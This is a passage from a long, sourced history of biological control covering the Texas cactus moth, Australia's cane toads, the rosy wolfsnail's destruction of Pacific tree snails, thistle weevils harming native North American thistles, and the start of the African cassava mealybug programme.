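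Someone photographed the cactus moth in Alvin, Texas, in July 2017. In the summer of 2018 federal staff destroyed infested cactus in four counties, but by November the moth had spread farther down the coast. From 2020 to 2023 researchers set 3,785 scent traps and caught 871 moths. The moth produces at least four generations a year in Texas, more than anyone has recorded elsewhere. In some years the front advanced up to 47 kilometres.

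The invasive moth's spread has slowed since 2022. The University of Texas at Austin estimated that it occupied 6.7 million acres in December 2023 and 7.3 million (about 30,000 square kilometres) a year later, an increase of about 9%. One proposed explanation is apparent competition, which is usually discussed in biological control as a danger to native species. South Texas has dense populations of native cactus moths, and the parasitoids that attack them also attack the invasive moth, so it may face many parasitoids there. The evidence so far is mainly that the spread slowed where native moths are common. Nobody has yet shown that parasitoids kill enough of the invasive moth's caterpillars to explain the slowdown.

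The moth does not always eliminate the cactus where it settles. Large plants lose whole sections, and the scattered pads can root and grow into many small plants. Ranchers then have more cactus to deal with, while quail and other wildlife lose the shelter of the large plants.

Teams in the United States, Mexico and Argentina worked for fifteen years on another biological control, *Apanteles opuntiarum*, an Argentine parasitoid wasp that attacks the cactus moth's caterpillars. They also tested whether the wasp attacks other species, which matters because the native cactus moths of Texas live in much the same way as the introduced one. Regulators had not approved a release by December 2024. In 2025 the University of Texas at Austin expected the first releases in Texas to begin later that year. In October 2025, Texas Invasives was still advising owners to cut off infested pads or remove whole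 plants, then burn them or chop them into small pieces.

Colin Morrison, who studies the moth in Texas, told Marfa Public Radio that people had gone to South America for the moth and were now going back for something to eat it. The wasp is much better documented than the moth was in 1957, but, like the moth, it cannot be recalled once released.

### What Puerto Rico reported about toads

Queensland's sugar growers had seen an insect control cactus. Their own pests were up to 13 native beetle species whose grubs eat cane roots. The industry's research body, the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, had worked on the problem for about 25 years, trying insecticides, soil fumigation, parasitic fungi and hand collection. The methods that showed promise were too expensive or hard to obtain. In *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (2012), Simon Miller, a librarian at the State Library of Queensland, suggests that the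 moth's success may have made the scientists too hopeful about their next import.

The next import, the cane toad, had a good reputation in Puerto Rico. The island had introduced the toads in 1920 and 1924 to eat the beetles whose grubs were destroying its sugarcane. George Wolcott, an entomologist at the island's experiment station, reported in 1934 that the grubs had gone from a major pest to "comparative rarity" in under ten years. Growers could now regrow cane from the roots left after harvest, which had been impossible when grubs ate them. In *The Present Status of White Grub Parasites in Puerto Rico*, Wolcott acknowledged that cane varieties and other things had changed over the same years, but he still gave the toad almost all the credit.

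A 1931 study of the toads' diet supported this. Raquel Dexter examined the stomachs of 300 toads from 18 places in the cane districts and found that adult beetles of the family that includes the cane pests made up 43.3% of the food by bulk. The rest was largely millipedes and weevils. Dexter presented the results in 1932 at a congress of sugar technologists in Puerto Rico. They so impressed Cyril Pemberton, who worked for the Hawaiian sugar planters, that he took about 150 toads home to Honolulu.

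Stomach contents show what a predator eats, but not whether its prey is becoming scarcer as a result. Nobody in Puerto Rico had set aside a district without toads for comparison. The zoologist W. J. Freeland argued in 1984 that extreme wet and dry seasons between 1930 and 1936, not the toads, had reduced the beetles. González-Orellana, in *Of Toads and May beetles*, thinks the surviving data cannot settle the question. One weakness of the weather explanation is that Wolcott was already describing a transformed industry in 1934, two years before those seasons ended. The toad may have deserved some of its reputation, but nobody had established how much.

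Wolcott also recorded effects on other insects. Dexter's toads had eaten a wasp whose young kill beetle grubs. The wasp had nearly vanished from a southern cane district where observers had once seen thousands, and it was five times as common in a crowded quarter of San Juan, where street traffic kept toads away. Its decline did not hurt cane growers, because the beetle it attacked was harmless to cane. A luminous click beetle, the cucubano, became scarce in the lowlands but remained plentiful in the mountains, where there were few toads. Wolcott regretted this in the later paper that called the toad an ever more lasting success (Wolcott, in *What the Giant Surinam Toad, Bufo marinus L., Is Eating Now*).

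### 102 toads

On the night of 1 June 1935, Pemberton, his colleague Harry Dennison and Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist from the Queensland bureau, drove around the suburbs of Honolulu and collected 51 female and 51 male toads from lawns. Mungomery packed them in damp wood shavings in two cases, and they reached Gordonvale in north Queensland on 22 June, thin and short of water. One male had died. The bureau kept the rest in a pen with a pond, where they laid eggs on 1 July. On 19 August, Mungomery and his junior, James Buzacott, released 2,400 young toads around Gordonvale. This account comes from *Introducing the cane toad* in the Queensland Historical Atlas.

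Hawaii had had toads for only three years by then. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* reports that the historian Peter Griggs found no evidence that the bureau checked whether a cane toad would eat a Queensland cane beetle. The eight weeks between the toads' arrival and release fell in the dry season, when the adult beetles are not about. A proper test would have meant waiting a few months for the summer rains. It is odd that the bureau did not wait, after years of careful trials with every other method. Mungomery himself had written in 1934 that the path to success in biological control was strewn with failures, according to *Unwelcome and unpredictable*, a history of Australian toad science.

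Some people did see problems. As the toads arrived, a Rockhampton newspaper pointed out that Puerto Rico's beetles return to the soil every morning, where a toad can catch them, while Queensland's greyback beetle spends about 14 days in the trees between emerging and returning to the soil to lay eggs. The article also said the toad was very unlikely to become a pest. Beekeepers worried from the start that toads would eat their bees.

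The most determined objector was Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, who met Pemberton in Sydney in September 1935 and was alarmed by his enthusiasm. Froggatt published a paper arguing that an animal that had no enemies, ate everything and bred all year "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". He lobbied the federal Department of Health, and its director-general, Dr Cumpston, banned further releases. PestSmart dates the ban to December 1935, but the Sydney press reported cane growers' protests against the ban on 29 November.

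The ban delayed releases for less than a year. The growers complained to Frank Bulcock, Queensland's agriculture minister, and he and the premier pressed the prime minister, Joseph Lyons. Brisbane and Sydney newspapers supported the releases. Lyons overruled the health department in 1936, and in September the bureau released thousands more toads. By then young toads were already living around Gordonvale and Innisfail, so a permanent ban would probably have slowed the invasion without preventing it.

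Nigel Turvey, who has studied the government files, stresses in Live Science's *Everyone Agreed* that the release was respectable, with endorsements from Australia's national science council, the industry, the state and the prime minister. Other entomologists called Froggatt's opinions "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of bias. Turvey blames the consensus for discouraging questions. That is partly fair, but Froggatt did get a ban, so somebody in government listened. Neither side had experimental evidence, so the side with industry backing won.

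### Why the cane did not benefit

The entomologists knew that greyback beetles fly, but they also knew that the beetles have to come down to lay their eggs in the soil, and they expected the toads to catch them there. The beetles' 14 days in the trees shortened the toads' opportunity without removing it. Flight therefore doesn't fully explain why the toads failed to control the beetles, although it is the best-known explanation and Turvey repeats a version of it.

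Rick Shine, who has led a long research programme on the toads, compared sugar-cane yields in the years around their release in the cane fields and found no sign of an increase (Cane Toads in Oz's *Debunking myths about cane toad impact*). Yields also vary with rainfall, cane varieties and fertiliser, so a small benefit might not show in these figures, but an effect as large as the one Wolcott described in Puerto Rico almost certainly would.

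Shine's group offers two explanations beyond toads eating too few beetles. Goannas, the Australian monitor lizards, eat cane beetles eagerly, but they died when they tried to eat toads, so farmers lost a predator of the beetles. Native rats, which eat sugar cane, can eat toads without harm, and they gained this new food as the goannas that hunted them disappeared. The toads may therefore have eaten some beetles but increased beetle numbers by killing goannas, while also adding to rat damage.

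These explanations are not equally well supported. Biologists have measured goanna deaths after toads arrive, and they know that goannas eat the beetles, but nobody measured how many beetles the goannas had been eating. Biologists infer the increase in rats around the cane fields from what rats eat and what eats them, because nobody was counting rats in 1936. The yield figures show that the toad failed as a control agent, but not how much of the failure was due to toads missing beetles and how much to toads killing goannas.

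Officials disagreed for years about the toad. In February 1947 Arthur Bell, who had recommended toads after visiting Puerto Rico and now directed the bureau, told a newspaper that they had done well against another cane insect, the beetle borer, but had not been much use against cane beetles. That same year the agriculture department told graziers, who feared that toads would poison their cattle's water, that toads had greatly improved the cane beetle situation. Miller found that the bureau's fifty-year history, published in 1950, mentions the toad only in passing. Its entomology chapter, by Mungomery, doesn't mention the toad.

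### The spread, and who died

Cane toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia. They reached Kakadu National Park in 2001 and later the Kimberley in the far north-west. Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* puts the westward advance at 40 to 60 kilometres a year.

Cane toads are fairly sedentary in Hawaii, while those at the western front in Australia travel much farther, as *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* describes. Part of the difference is inherited. When researchers raised the young of toads from different regions in captivity, many of the differences in shape and behaviour persisted, and *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* takes this as a sign of adaptation since 1935. A plausible mechanism is that the fastest toads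 reach the front first and breed with one another there. Even a thorough study of the 101 founders would therefore have underestimated how fast their descendants would spread.

Toads harm native animals mainly by being eaten. Glands in their skin hold a poison unlike any in Australian frogs, and a lizard, snake or marsupial that hunts frogs may die from eating a single toad. At many sites in the tropical north, more than 90% of the top predators died within months of the toads' arrival. The long-term effects are more mixed. The table draws on *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* for the lizards and on Cane Toads in Oz for the quoll and the snake.

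| Predator | When toads arrive | Where toads have lived for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow-spotted monitor | Numbers fall by more than 90% | Present but still rare |
| Lace monitor | Numbers fall at the invasion front | Common at many sites |
| Northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial | Numbers fall | Recovering in Queensland, where quolls have an inherited reluctance to eat toads |
| Red-bellied blacksnake | Many snakes die | Persists, because the survivors' young avoid toads or tolerate the poison |

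Barramundi, several frogs and the mouse-like marsupials called planigales learn to avoid toads after eating one and falling ill. The blacksnake learns slowly, so its recovery has depended on selection. Snakes that happened not to eat toads, or that could tolerate the poison, survived to breed. Such recovery needs a population large enough to contain a few of these individuals, and it is not always quick, as with the yellow-spotted monitor.

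According to Cane Toads in Oz, toads are not known or even suspected to have driven any Australian species extinct, though many people assume they have. The evidence is limited because nobody surveyed the toad's effects on native animals until 1975, forty years after its introduction, and no detailed counts exist from before the invasion. Snakes and lizards are much more common at sites toads colonized long ago than at sites they reached only a few years ago, but biologists cannot tell whether the populations have returned to their original size.

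Several species do well around toads. The keelback, a snake whose ancestors lived alongside toads in Asia, eats them safely. Hawks feed on toads killed on roads, meat ants carry off tiny young toads, and some water beetles prefer toad tadpoles to frog tadpoles. Several studies, some counting frogs and others recording their calls before and after toads arrived, have found no decline in native frogs, although the Queensland Historical Atlas lists them among the species harmed, on the reasonable ground that toads compete with them for food. Toads eat a few frogs, but they also kill the snakes and goannas that eat many more.

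### Training predators and removing tadpoles

Cane toads do the most damage when a predator first encounters one, so one countermeasure is to make that first encounter survivable. Researchers gave young northern quolls a small dead toad laced with a drug that causes nausea, and the quolls learned to associate toads with sickness. Stephanie O'Donnell fitted trained and untrained quolls with radio transmitters and released them, and the trained ones survived better. The drawback is that people have to handle each quoll individually.

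Researchers teach wild monitors to avoid cane toads by releasing young toads just ahead of the invasion front. These toads are too small to kill a large lizard but poisonous enough to make it ill. In trials in the Kimberley, yellow-spotted monitors survived in far greater numbers where researchers had done this than where they had not. The method does not reduce the number of toads, and it requires conservationists to bring toads into areas that are still free of them, though this is easier to accept when the front is due to arrive within months.

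Volunteers collect adult cane toads by the sackful, but *Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas* notes that collecting alone has little effect on numbers, because a female can lay tens of thousands of eggs at a time. Combining it with attacks on eggs and tadpoles works better. For several years Australian scientists also tried to develop a modified virus that would spread from toad to toad and make each toad's immune system disrupt its change from tadpole to adult, but they did not produce a usable tool. Such a virus would also have raised the question of how it might affect cane toads in Central and South America, where they are native.

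A more promising approach exploits the tadpoles' own behaviour. Cane toad tadpoles eat newly laid cane toad eggs, which removes future competitors from the pond. In *Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, Crossland, Haramura and colleagues (2012) found in laboratory trials that the tadpoles locate the eggs by following the toad poison in them. They then baited funnel traps with that poison and set them in natural ponds. The traps removed nearly all the toad tadpoles and caught few native animals, because the poison repels most native species. Each pond has to be trapped separately, and toads breed in cattle dams, puddles and floodplains over an area twice the size of France, so traps suit isolated water or a reserve that someone will visit repeatedly.

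Shine's group has since used gene editing to prolong the egg-eating stage. An ordinary tadpole stops eating eggs after a few weeks, when it turns into a toad and leaves the water. The edited tadpoles, nicknamed Peter Pan tadpoles, keep growing but never make that change, so in a pond they should go on eating each new batch of toad eggs for much longer. The first results came from captive animals and do not show that the tadpoles can hold down toad numbers in a floodplain full of predators.

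An edited tadpole never becomes an adult, so it cannot breed or spread to other ponds. Any mistake would end when the released tadpoles died, but people would have to release more every season.

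## 1955 to 1990: the rosy wolfsnail and the thistle weevil

The giant African snail, which eats a wide range of crops and garden plants, became established in Hawaii in 1936. In 1955 Hawaiian officials released the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from the south-eastern United States, to control it. Entomologists in Canada released a European weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, against musk thistle in 1968, and entomologists in the United States did the same a year later. The wolfsnail ate native snails wherever officials took it, and the weevil spread from musk thistle to native thistles. Snail specialists had warned about the wolfsnail, and European records already showed which kinds of thistle the weevil could live on.

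### A snail to eat snails

The search for an enemy of the giant African snail began in 1947. According to Christensen, Cowie and colleagues (2021), in *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, the groups behind it were a board of the US National Research Council, Hawaii's agriculture board and the Hawaiian Sugar Planters' Association, for which Pemberton had fetched toads from Puerto Rico. Officials eventually released 17 species of predatory snail, and at least three became established. The most destructive was the wolfsnail, *Euglandina rosea*. Biologists have since found that officials moved at least two species around the Pacific under that name.

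The wolfsnail follows other snails' slime trails, along the ground or several metres up a tree, and eats most kinds of snail it catches. Hawaii's native tree snails had evolved without such a predator. *Achatinella*, a genus found only on the island of Oahu, matures slowly and bears only a few young a year.

Malacologists, who study snails, objected from the start, predicting that the imported predators would probably destroy the native land snails and would fail to control the African one. Christensen and colleagues, who are malacologists themselves, hold that both predictions came true. Nobody has shown that the wolfsnail controlled the African snail anywhere. African snails did become scarcer on some islands, but their populations often boom and then collapse without any predator, and a decline after a release is weak evidence if nobody counted the snails beforehand. This doesn't rule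 out a benefit, but an unproven benefit was a poor reason for agricultural authorities to keep sending the wolfsnail to more islands, as they did into the 1990s.

Christensen and colleagues list the wolfsnail as probably the main cause of many extinctions in Hawaii and French Polynesia, and also on Bermuda, Mauritius and Rodrigues. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has legally protected nine snail species from American Pacific islands and the whole genus *Achatinella*, and concluded that deliberately introduced control agents endanger all of them. The wolfsnail and snail-killing flies both threaten Newcomb's snail, a freshwater species. Officials began releasing the flies in 1958 to control the pond snails that carry liver fluke, but nobody had tested whether the flies would attack Hawaii's native pond snails.

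Trained entomologists released the rosy wolfsnail under a regulatory system that Hawaii had set up in 1944. The release therefore does not fit the explanation, offered by defenders of biological control, that "untrained individuals with no state supervision" caused the field's early disasters. The entomologists knew insects, many of which eat only one or two hosts, and they applied the same method to a predator with a much broader diet.

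### The Society Islands

The Society Islands of French Polynesia, which include Tahiti and Moorea, had more than fifty species of small tree snail, most of them in the genus *Partula*. Nearly every species lived on only one island. The snails fed on plant tissue, debris and the film of fungi and algae that grows on leaves. Geneticists knew them well because Bryan Clarke and Jim Murray had used Moorea's snails since 1962 to study how species form.

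French Polynesia released the wolfsnail on Tahiti in 1974 and on Moorea in 1977, also to control the giant African snail. By 1974, Hawaii had had the wolfsnail for almost twenty years. Gerlach (2026) records in *Extinction accounts* that nobody monitored either release. Biologists first surveyed Moorea for the wolfsnail in 1980 and found that it had spread beyond its release point. By 1982 it was widespread, and in the areas it had reached they found only small numbers of one *Partula* species. At least three-quarters of the islands' *Partula* species disappeared from the wild, most of them within about ten years and some within only a year or two of the wolfsnail's arrival.

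The rate at which *Partula* breed explains much of the speed of their decline. They give birth to live young, and an adult produces between 4 and 41 a year, depending on the species. One wolfsnail eats an estimated 45 to 52 snails of that size in a year. For the slowest-breeding species, that equals the yearly offspring of at least eleven adults. Wolfsnails also breed quickly, so their numbers can rise while *Partula* are still plentiful.

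### Rats, collectors and lost forest

Rats eat island snails, people clear their forests, and collectors took them in enormous numbers, so the wolfsnail's arrival shortly before an extinction doesn't prove that it was the cause. The evidence that the wolfsnail caused extinctions is unusually good in the Society Islands.

Collecting is the easiest cause to check, because collectors kept records. The zoologist Henry Crampton gathered 400,000 of these snails in the early twentieth century. When Murray and Clarke compared the populations of 1962 with his records, they found that differences in collecting sites could explain any notable change. They then took about 100,000 snails from Moorea themselves. At their estimated densities of 11,200 to 15,000 snails per hectare, that many would live on roughly seven to nine hectares of an island that covers more than 13,000 hectares.

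Islanders also made the shells into necklaces of about 250 and crowns of about 500. Gerlach found 70 such objects from the Society Islands in the world's museums. Necklace makers used adults, leaving younger snails to replace them, whereas the wolfsnail ate snails of every age. On Huahine, however, collecting may have weakened the population before the wolfsnail arrived. A visiting naturalist noted in 1937 that people were shipping one of the island's species to Tahiti by the tens of thousands, and in the 1990s Huahine's snails were scarcer and less genetically varied than those of Tahiti or Moorea.

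Changes to the forest are a weak explanation too. Most *Partula* were not tied to particular plants, and they tolerated the foreign plants that had invaded their habitat. Rats had lived on the islands for centuries, yet the snails were still abundant in the early 1970s. The timing also fits the wolfsnail as the cause. *Partula* vanished from Tahiti and Moorea in the 1980s, after the releases of the 1970s, and from Huahine, Raiatea, Tahaa and Bora Bora in the 1990s. According to *Moorean tree snail survival revisited*, officials released the wolfsnail on other islands of the group in the 1980s and 1990s. Gerlach attributes the extinctions to the wolfsnail alone, and the evidence supports this for most of the islands.

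The wolfsnail's share of the losses in Hawaii is harder to determine, because collectors and forest clearance had depleted the tree snails long before 1955, and rats were also eating them. Empty shells can help identify the predator, since a rat usually gnaws or breaks the shell, while a wolfsnail leaves a large shell intact and may swallow a small snail whole. But the shells don't show how many snails the population could have lost without declining.

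### *Partula* after the wolfsnail

Since 1995, biologists have found small surviving populations of *Partula* on Tahiti, Moorea, Raiatea and Huahine. Some live at high altitude or on headlands, which the wolfsnail was slow to reach. Others breed relatively fast or keep to the treetops. These populations often disappear from one patch and turn up in another, and Gerlach infers that they survive as a metapopulation, a set of scattered groups that replace one another as some die out. The wolfsnail has become scarcer since most of the *Partula* disappeared.

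Conservationists had taken some species into captivity as the wild populations collapsed, and zoos have bred them for about four decades. Conservationists now release captive-bred snails on the islands. In 2024 field staff on Moorea found unmarked adults of *Partula tohiveana*, a species that had been extinct in the wild. Staff mark snails before releasing them, so the unmarked adults had been born on the island.

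Snails on the islands still face two introduced predators, the wolfsnail and the New Guinea flatworm, *Platydemus manokwari*. People have spread the flatworm around the Pacific, sometimes deliberately as a control agent. On Chichijima, in Japan's Ogasawara Islands, it has eliminated most of the native land snails and almost all of the wolfsnails. Gerlach nevertheless thinks predation in the Society Islands is now too low to wipe out the surviving groups, and argues that scattered releases could let *Partula* live alongside both predators.

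### The tests for the thistle weevil

Musk thistle is a spiny Eurasian plant that takes over pasture because cattle avoid it. The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* lays its eggs on the flower heads, and the larvae tunnel in and destroy the developing seed. Musk thistle belongs to the genus *Carduus*, which has no native species in North America, but the closely related genus *Cirsium* has more than ninety.

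Entomologists had tested this control agent much more thoroughly than anyone tested the mongoose or the cane toad. Louda, Pemberton and colleagues (2003), in *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles’ Heel of Biological Control?*, summarise what they knew before the release:

- In the field in Europe, the weevil used seven of nine *Carduus* species and four of 17 *Cirsium* species, as well as two thistles from other genera.
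- In cages with no alternative food, adults refused the crop plants but ate 12 of 16 European thistles.
- When adults had a choice, they preferred musk thistle to nine of 11 other thistles.
- Females laid eggs on all four European thistles that researchers offered them, two of them *Cirsium*, and the young completed their development on all four.

The people deciding whether to release the weevil cared most that it refused crops. Hinz and colleagues note that nobody then required tests on native plants. Researchers tested only one native North American thistle, wavyleaf thistle, and only to see whether adults would eat its leaves, which they did inconsistently. Nobody checked whether females would lay eggs on its flower heads, although the larvae do the damage to a thistle.

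Entomologists recognised that the weevil might use native *Cirsium* thistles, but they expected little harm. It generally preferred musk thistle, and on *Cirsium* more of its larvae died and the emerging adults were about 10% smaller. Native thistles also grew sparsely, so they seemed unlikely to support many weevils. Some ranchers thought damage to native thistles would be a benefit.

In Virginia, where entomologists released the weevil in 1969, it reduced the density of musk thistle at one site by about 95% within roughly six years. Results elsewhere were more mixed, partly because musk thistle flowers over a long season and its later heads can escape attack. Ranchers and agencies carried weevils to new pastures for three decades.

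Soon after the weevil's release, entomologists found it developing on wavyleaf thistle, the one native species they had tested, and later on 17 *Cirsium* species in California, three of them rare. Weevils from some of these native thistles were larger than those from *Carduus*, although the cage tests had suggested the opposite. By 2001 observers had recorded the weevil on 22 native species.

### Platte thistle in Nebraska

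For most of those 22 plants, the records show only that the weevil ate them. One exception was Platte thistle, *Cirsium canescens*, which grows sparsely in the Sand Hills, a region of grass-covered dunes in Nebraska and neighbouring states. Researchers were already conducting a long study of it when the weevil arrived.

The ecologist Svata Louda and a colleague had been measuring how much native insects reduced the Platte thistle's numbers. From 1990 Louda's team followed every Platte thistle in five plots at Arapaho Prairie, a nature reserve with no musk thistle. They gave each plant a numbered aluminium tag, measured it twice a year and recorded the damage to its leaves and flower heads. Elsewhere on the prairie they bagged the heads of other plants and later dissected them to count the seeds and insects inside.

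The weevil appeared on the reserve's Platte thistles in 1993, more than twenty years after its release in Nebraska, so a monitoring programme that ran for ten years after the release would have missed it. By 1996, a flower head with weevils produced about five viable seeds, compared with about 35 in a similar head without them. Louda's team published these results in *Science* in 1997. In the same issue, the ecologist Donald Strong wrote of "biocontrol gone haywire", according to UC Davis' *Researcher Calls for More Careful Use of Biological Controls*.

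Platte thistle is more vulnerable to seed loss than many plants because it flowers once and dies, cannot spread by its roots, and has seeds that do not survive in the soil from one year to the next. Earlier experiments had also shown that seed supply limited its numbers. Rose, Louda and Rees (2005), in *Demographic and evolutionary impacts of native and invasive insect herbivores*, reported that the total number of plants in the plots varied between 56 and 529 up to 2002 and declined consistently after 1993. Only one plant flowered in 1999.

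Weather or a change in the prairie might also reduce a thistle population. Ecologists later sowed extra Platte thistle seed at two sites and followed the plants for nine years. Both seedlings and flowering adults increased, so the ground was still suitable and the plants were short of seed. This makes the weevil the most likely cause of the decline, though there are no similar plots without weevils to compare over the same years.

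A native fly whose larvae also live in the flower heads became scarcer as the weevil multiplied. This was probably an indirect effect, since the two insects share the same food.

### What the population models add

The counts show a decline, and a population model can estimate how much of it the weevil accounts for. The models again turn on the yearly growth factor λ:

*N(t + 1) = λN(t)*,

where *N(t)* is the number of plants in year *t*. If λ stays the same, the population after *t* years is λ*ᵗ* times its starting size. Suppose 500 thistles have a λ of 1.05. After 14 years there are about 990, nearly double. If insects take enough seed to lower λ to 0.95, the same 500 plants shrink to about 244 in 14 years. A change of a tenth in λ turns a doubling into a halving, and in any single year it would be hard to distinguish from bad weather.

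Rose and colleagues calculated the thistles' population growth rate, λ, from the field measurements. They estimated each plant's survival, flowering, growth and seed output from the diameter of its root crown rather than from its life stage. They then reduced the seed count to account for insect damage and multiplied it by the fraction of seeds that became seedlings, which averaged about 7%. Leaf damage had no detectable effect on growth or survival, so only attacks on flower heads affected λ. The researchers made the calculation with and without each group of insects, and used a second version of the model to estimate the population size at which the thistles would level off.

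| Insects in the flower heads | λ | Population when it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | About 5,000 |
| Native insects only | 1.05 | About 600 |
| Native insects and the weevil, with eggs spread evenly | Below 1 after 1995 | Up to 95% smaller |
| Native insects and the weevil, with eggs clumped | Below 1 after 1995 | Up to 69% smaller |

About 500 plants grew in the plots before the weevil arrived, close to the 600 in the second row, which is some reason to trust the model. Without any insects, Platte thistle would double about every two years. Native insects already prevented nearly all of that growth, so a small amount of additional damage from the weevil was enough to push λ below 1.

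The last two rows differ because weevils crowd some plants and miss others. In the fitted model, each weevil egg on a plant lowers its seed output by about 2%, and the losses compound. If two plants would each make 100 seeds without weevils and each receives 50 eggs, both make about 37 seeds, for a total of 74. If one plant receives all 100 eggs, it makes about 14 seeds and the other still makes 100, for a total of 114. Eggs in the field were distributed more like the second case, so an estimate based only on the average egg count would exaggerate the harm.

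Rose and colleagues concluded that the weevil could drive Platte thistle extinct, but that conclusion depends on a constant fraction of seeds becoming seedlings. The field data suggested that a seed's chances improve when seeds are scarce. In the second version of the model, which includes this effect, the population shrinks but does not disappear. At the largest reduction in the clumped case, the plots would hold roughly 190 plants instead of 600.

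Blossey, Dávalos and colleagues (2018), in *A proposal to use plant demographic data*, cite the same work in support of a milder view. They agree that nobody should have approved the weevil, but they describe its effects as variable and "not as catastrophic as previously feared". Some native thistles have growing populations even under attack. Rose and colleagues had noted that attacks on Platte thistle seemed to be easing as the plant grew scarce, while attacks on the later-flowering wavyleaf thistle were increasing. Platte thistle still grows in the Sand Hills, where a writer for Nebraskaland (2026) found it blooming and full of bumble bees at a wildlife refuge.

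### The second weevil

*Larinus carlinae*, long known as *Larinus planus*, also eats thistle seed. In the 1960s entomologists considering it for release offered it six European *Cirsium* species, and it accepted all six. They judged its diet broader than that of *Rhinocyllus* and did not release it. It reached the north-eastern United States anyway, apparently by accident, and in 1971 entomologists found it there in fields of Canada thistle, a European weed despite its name.

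This made the weevil a candidate for biological control again. For a proposed release in Canada, the entomologist Alec McClay tested it around 1990 on five native thistles. Adults appeared to eat less of them than of Canada thistle, but the difference was not statistically significant. Females laid eggs on two of the native species and larvae developed, though no adults emerged. McClay concluded that the weevil was "unlikely to form significant populations" on native thistles and recommended considering its redistribution. State and federal agencies then carried it to six western states. Louda and colleagues found that the agencies had apparently done so without a formal evaluation by the government's main advisory group on such releases.

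In 1999 researchers in western Colorado found the weevil on Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native, where it had destroyed 75% of the main seed-producing heads. Takahashi et al. (2009) put the resulting loss of viable seed at 58.1%. The researchers found no sign of the weevil on nearby Canada thistle, a weed. Takahashi et al. also note that ecologists discovered the harm from both weevils by luck, during other research, and that no one had planned monitoring to detect it.

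Pitcher's thistle could withstand less loss than either of the other two. It grows on the dunes and shores of the Great Lakes and flowers only once, at three to eight years old, according to *The interface between rare plant management and genetics*. The United States listed it as threatened in 1988, when shoreline use was breaking up its habitat. In *Effects of a non-native biocontrol weevil, Larinus planus, and other emerging threats*, Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2012) measured *Larinus* damage in a Wisconsin state park and applied the measurements to two populations that the weevil had not yet reached, which other ecologists had followed for 16 and 23 years.

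The calculated losses lowered λ by 10 to 12%. The projected time to extinction fell from 24 years to 13 for the Michigan population and from eight years to five for the Indiana population. Both were projected to die out even without the weevil. The drop matters more for the many populations of Pitcher's thistle with a λ close to 1, because a population that had been holding steady would halve in less than seven years.

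*Rhinocyllus* also threatens Pitcher's thistle. In laboratory tests, it fed and laid eggs on this plant as readily as on musk thistle. Ecologists estimated that if it attacked Pitcher's thistle as heavily as it attacked Platte thistle, the plant's annual population growth rate (λ) would fall from 0.99 to 0.87, and a population would halve in five years instead of 67.

These projections isolate the weevils' effect, but shoreline conditions also threaten the plant. *Demography and threats to population growth of Cirsium pitcheri* reports on Wisconsin plants tracked from 2011 to 2022. Survival fell sharply in years when Lake Michigan was high and storms eroded or buried the dunes, and year-to-year variation was large enough to mask the overall effect of seed-eaters. *Long-term Demography of Cirsium pitcheri*, from the Chicago Botanic Garden, describes a project to estimate the effects of both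 weevils, a third thistle-eating weevil and climate change across the plant's whole range.

### Was the harm predictable?

Hoddle (2004), in *The Strength of Biological Control in the Battle against Invasive Pests*, answered the critics by arguing that the tests had worked. Both weevils ate and bred on many thistles in Europe, so nobody should have been surprised when they did the same in America. Hoddle thought that the value people placed on native thistles had changed, and that the rules on moving the insects had been too loose. Hinz and colleagues also class the attacks as predictable, but add that the tests did not show how heavy the attacks would be.

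Hoddle is largely right about the range of plants. In 1968 the European records alone were enough to predict that *Rhinocyllus* would use some native *Cirsium*, and few people involved would have given up control of musk thistle to protect a wildflower. But their confidence that the damage would be slight rested on factual claims, not values, and some of those claims were wrong. Adult weevils from some native thistles were larger, not smaller, and sparse growth did not protect Platte thistle. An inexpensive cage test with native flower heads could have checked the claim about weevil size before the release.

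The argument that these introductions reflected older values fits *Larinus* less well. By 1990 people had begun to care about native thistles, so researchers were testing them and found that the weevil laid eggs and its larvae grew on two species. Agencies distributed the weevil anyway. The argument fits the wolfsnail even less well, because malacologists had told the authorities in advance which animals would die.

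In August 2000 the US Department of Agriculture removed *Rhinocyllus* from its list of insects that people could move between states without fresh approval. By then the weevil had been breeding on native thistles for nearly thirty years.

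## 1970 to now: successful programmes and how often releases work

While the wolfsnail was wiping out Moorea's tree snails and the thistle weevil was spreading through Nebraska, other releases ended some of the worst pest outbreaks in the tropics. Most of the agents in these programmes were insects with narrow diets, and researchers tracked several of them for years. But only about one in ten recorded introductions of insects against insect pests has brought the pest under satisfactory control.

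### The cassava mealybug

Cassava is a South American shrub whose starchy roots are a staple food across tropical Africa. The cassava mealybug, a sap-sucking insect also from South America, was accidentally introduced to Africa, where entomologists found it in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) in 1972. Ten years later it had spread to Senegal and Malawi, and Herren and Lema (1982), in *CMB*, estimated the losses at more than two billion dollars a year. According to Neuenschwander (2010), in *Importance of biological control for tropical Africa*, the mealybug spread about 100 kilometres a year and initially reduced yields by 80% on average. The small farmers who grew most of the crop often could not use chemical control.

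Hans Herren coordinated the response from the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture, which had stations in Nigeria and Benin. Entomologists at first mistook another mealybug in northern South America for the pest, which delayed the project. They imported that insect's parasitoids but found them unsuited to the African pest and never released them. In 1981 a colleague found the right parasitoid, a small wasp called *Anagyrus lopezi*, in Paraguay. It passed through quarantine in England before going to Africa for breeding.

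The wasp's young develop inside the mealybug and kill it. The wasps spread about 25 kilometres per two-week generation. At that rate they would cover some 650 kilometres a year, more than six times as far as the mealybug. Staff made about 150 releases between 1981 and 1995. Some were mainly to placate officials, and some were so close together that the wasps would have reached the sites anyway. The wasp established in 26 African countries, according to Neuenschwander's *Biological control of the cassava mealybug in Africa* (2001).

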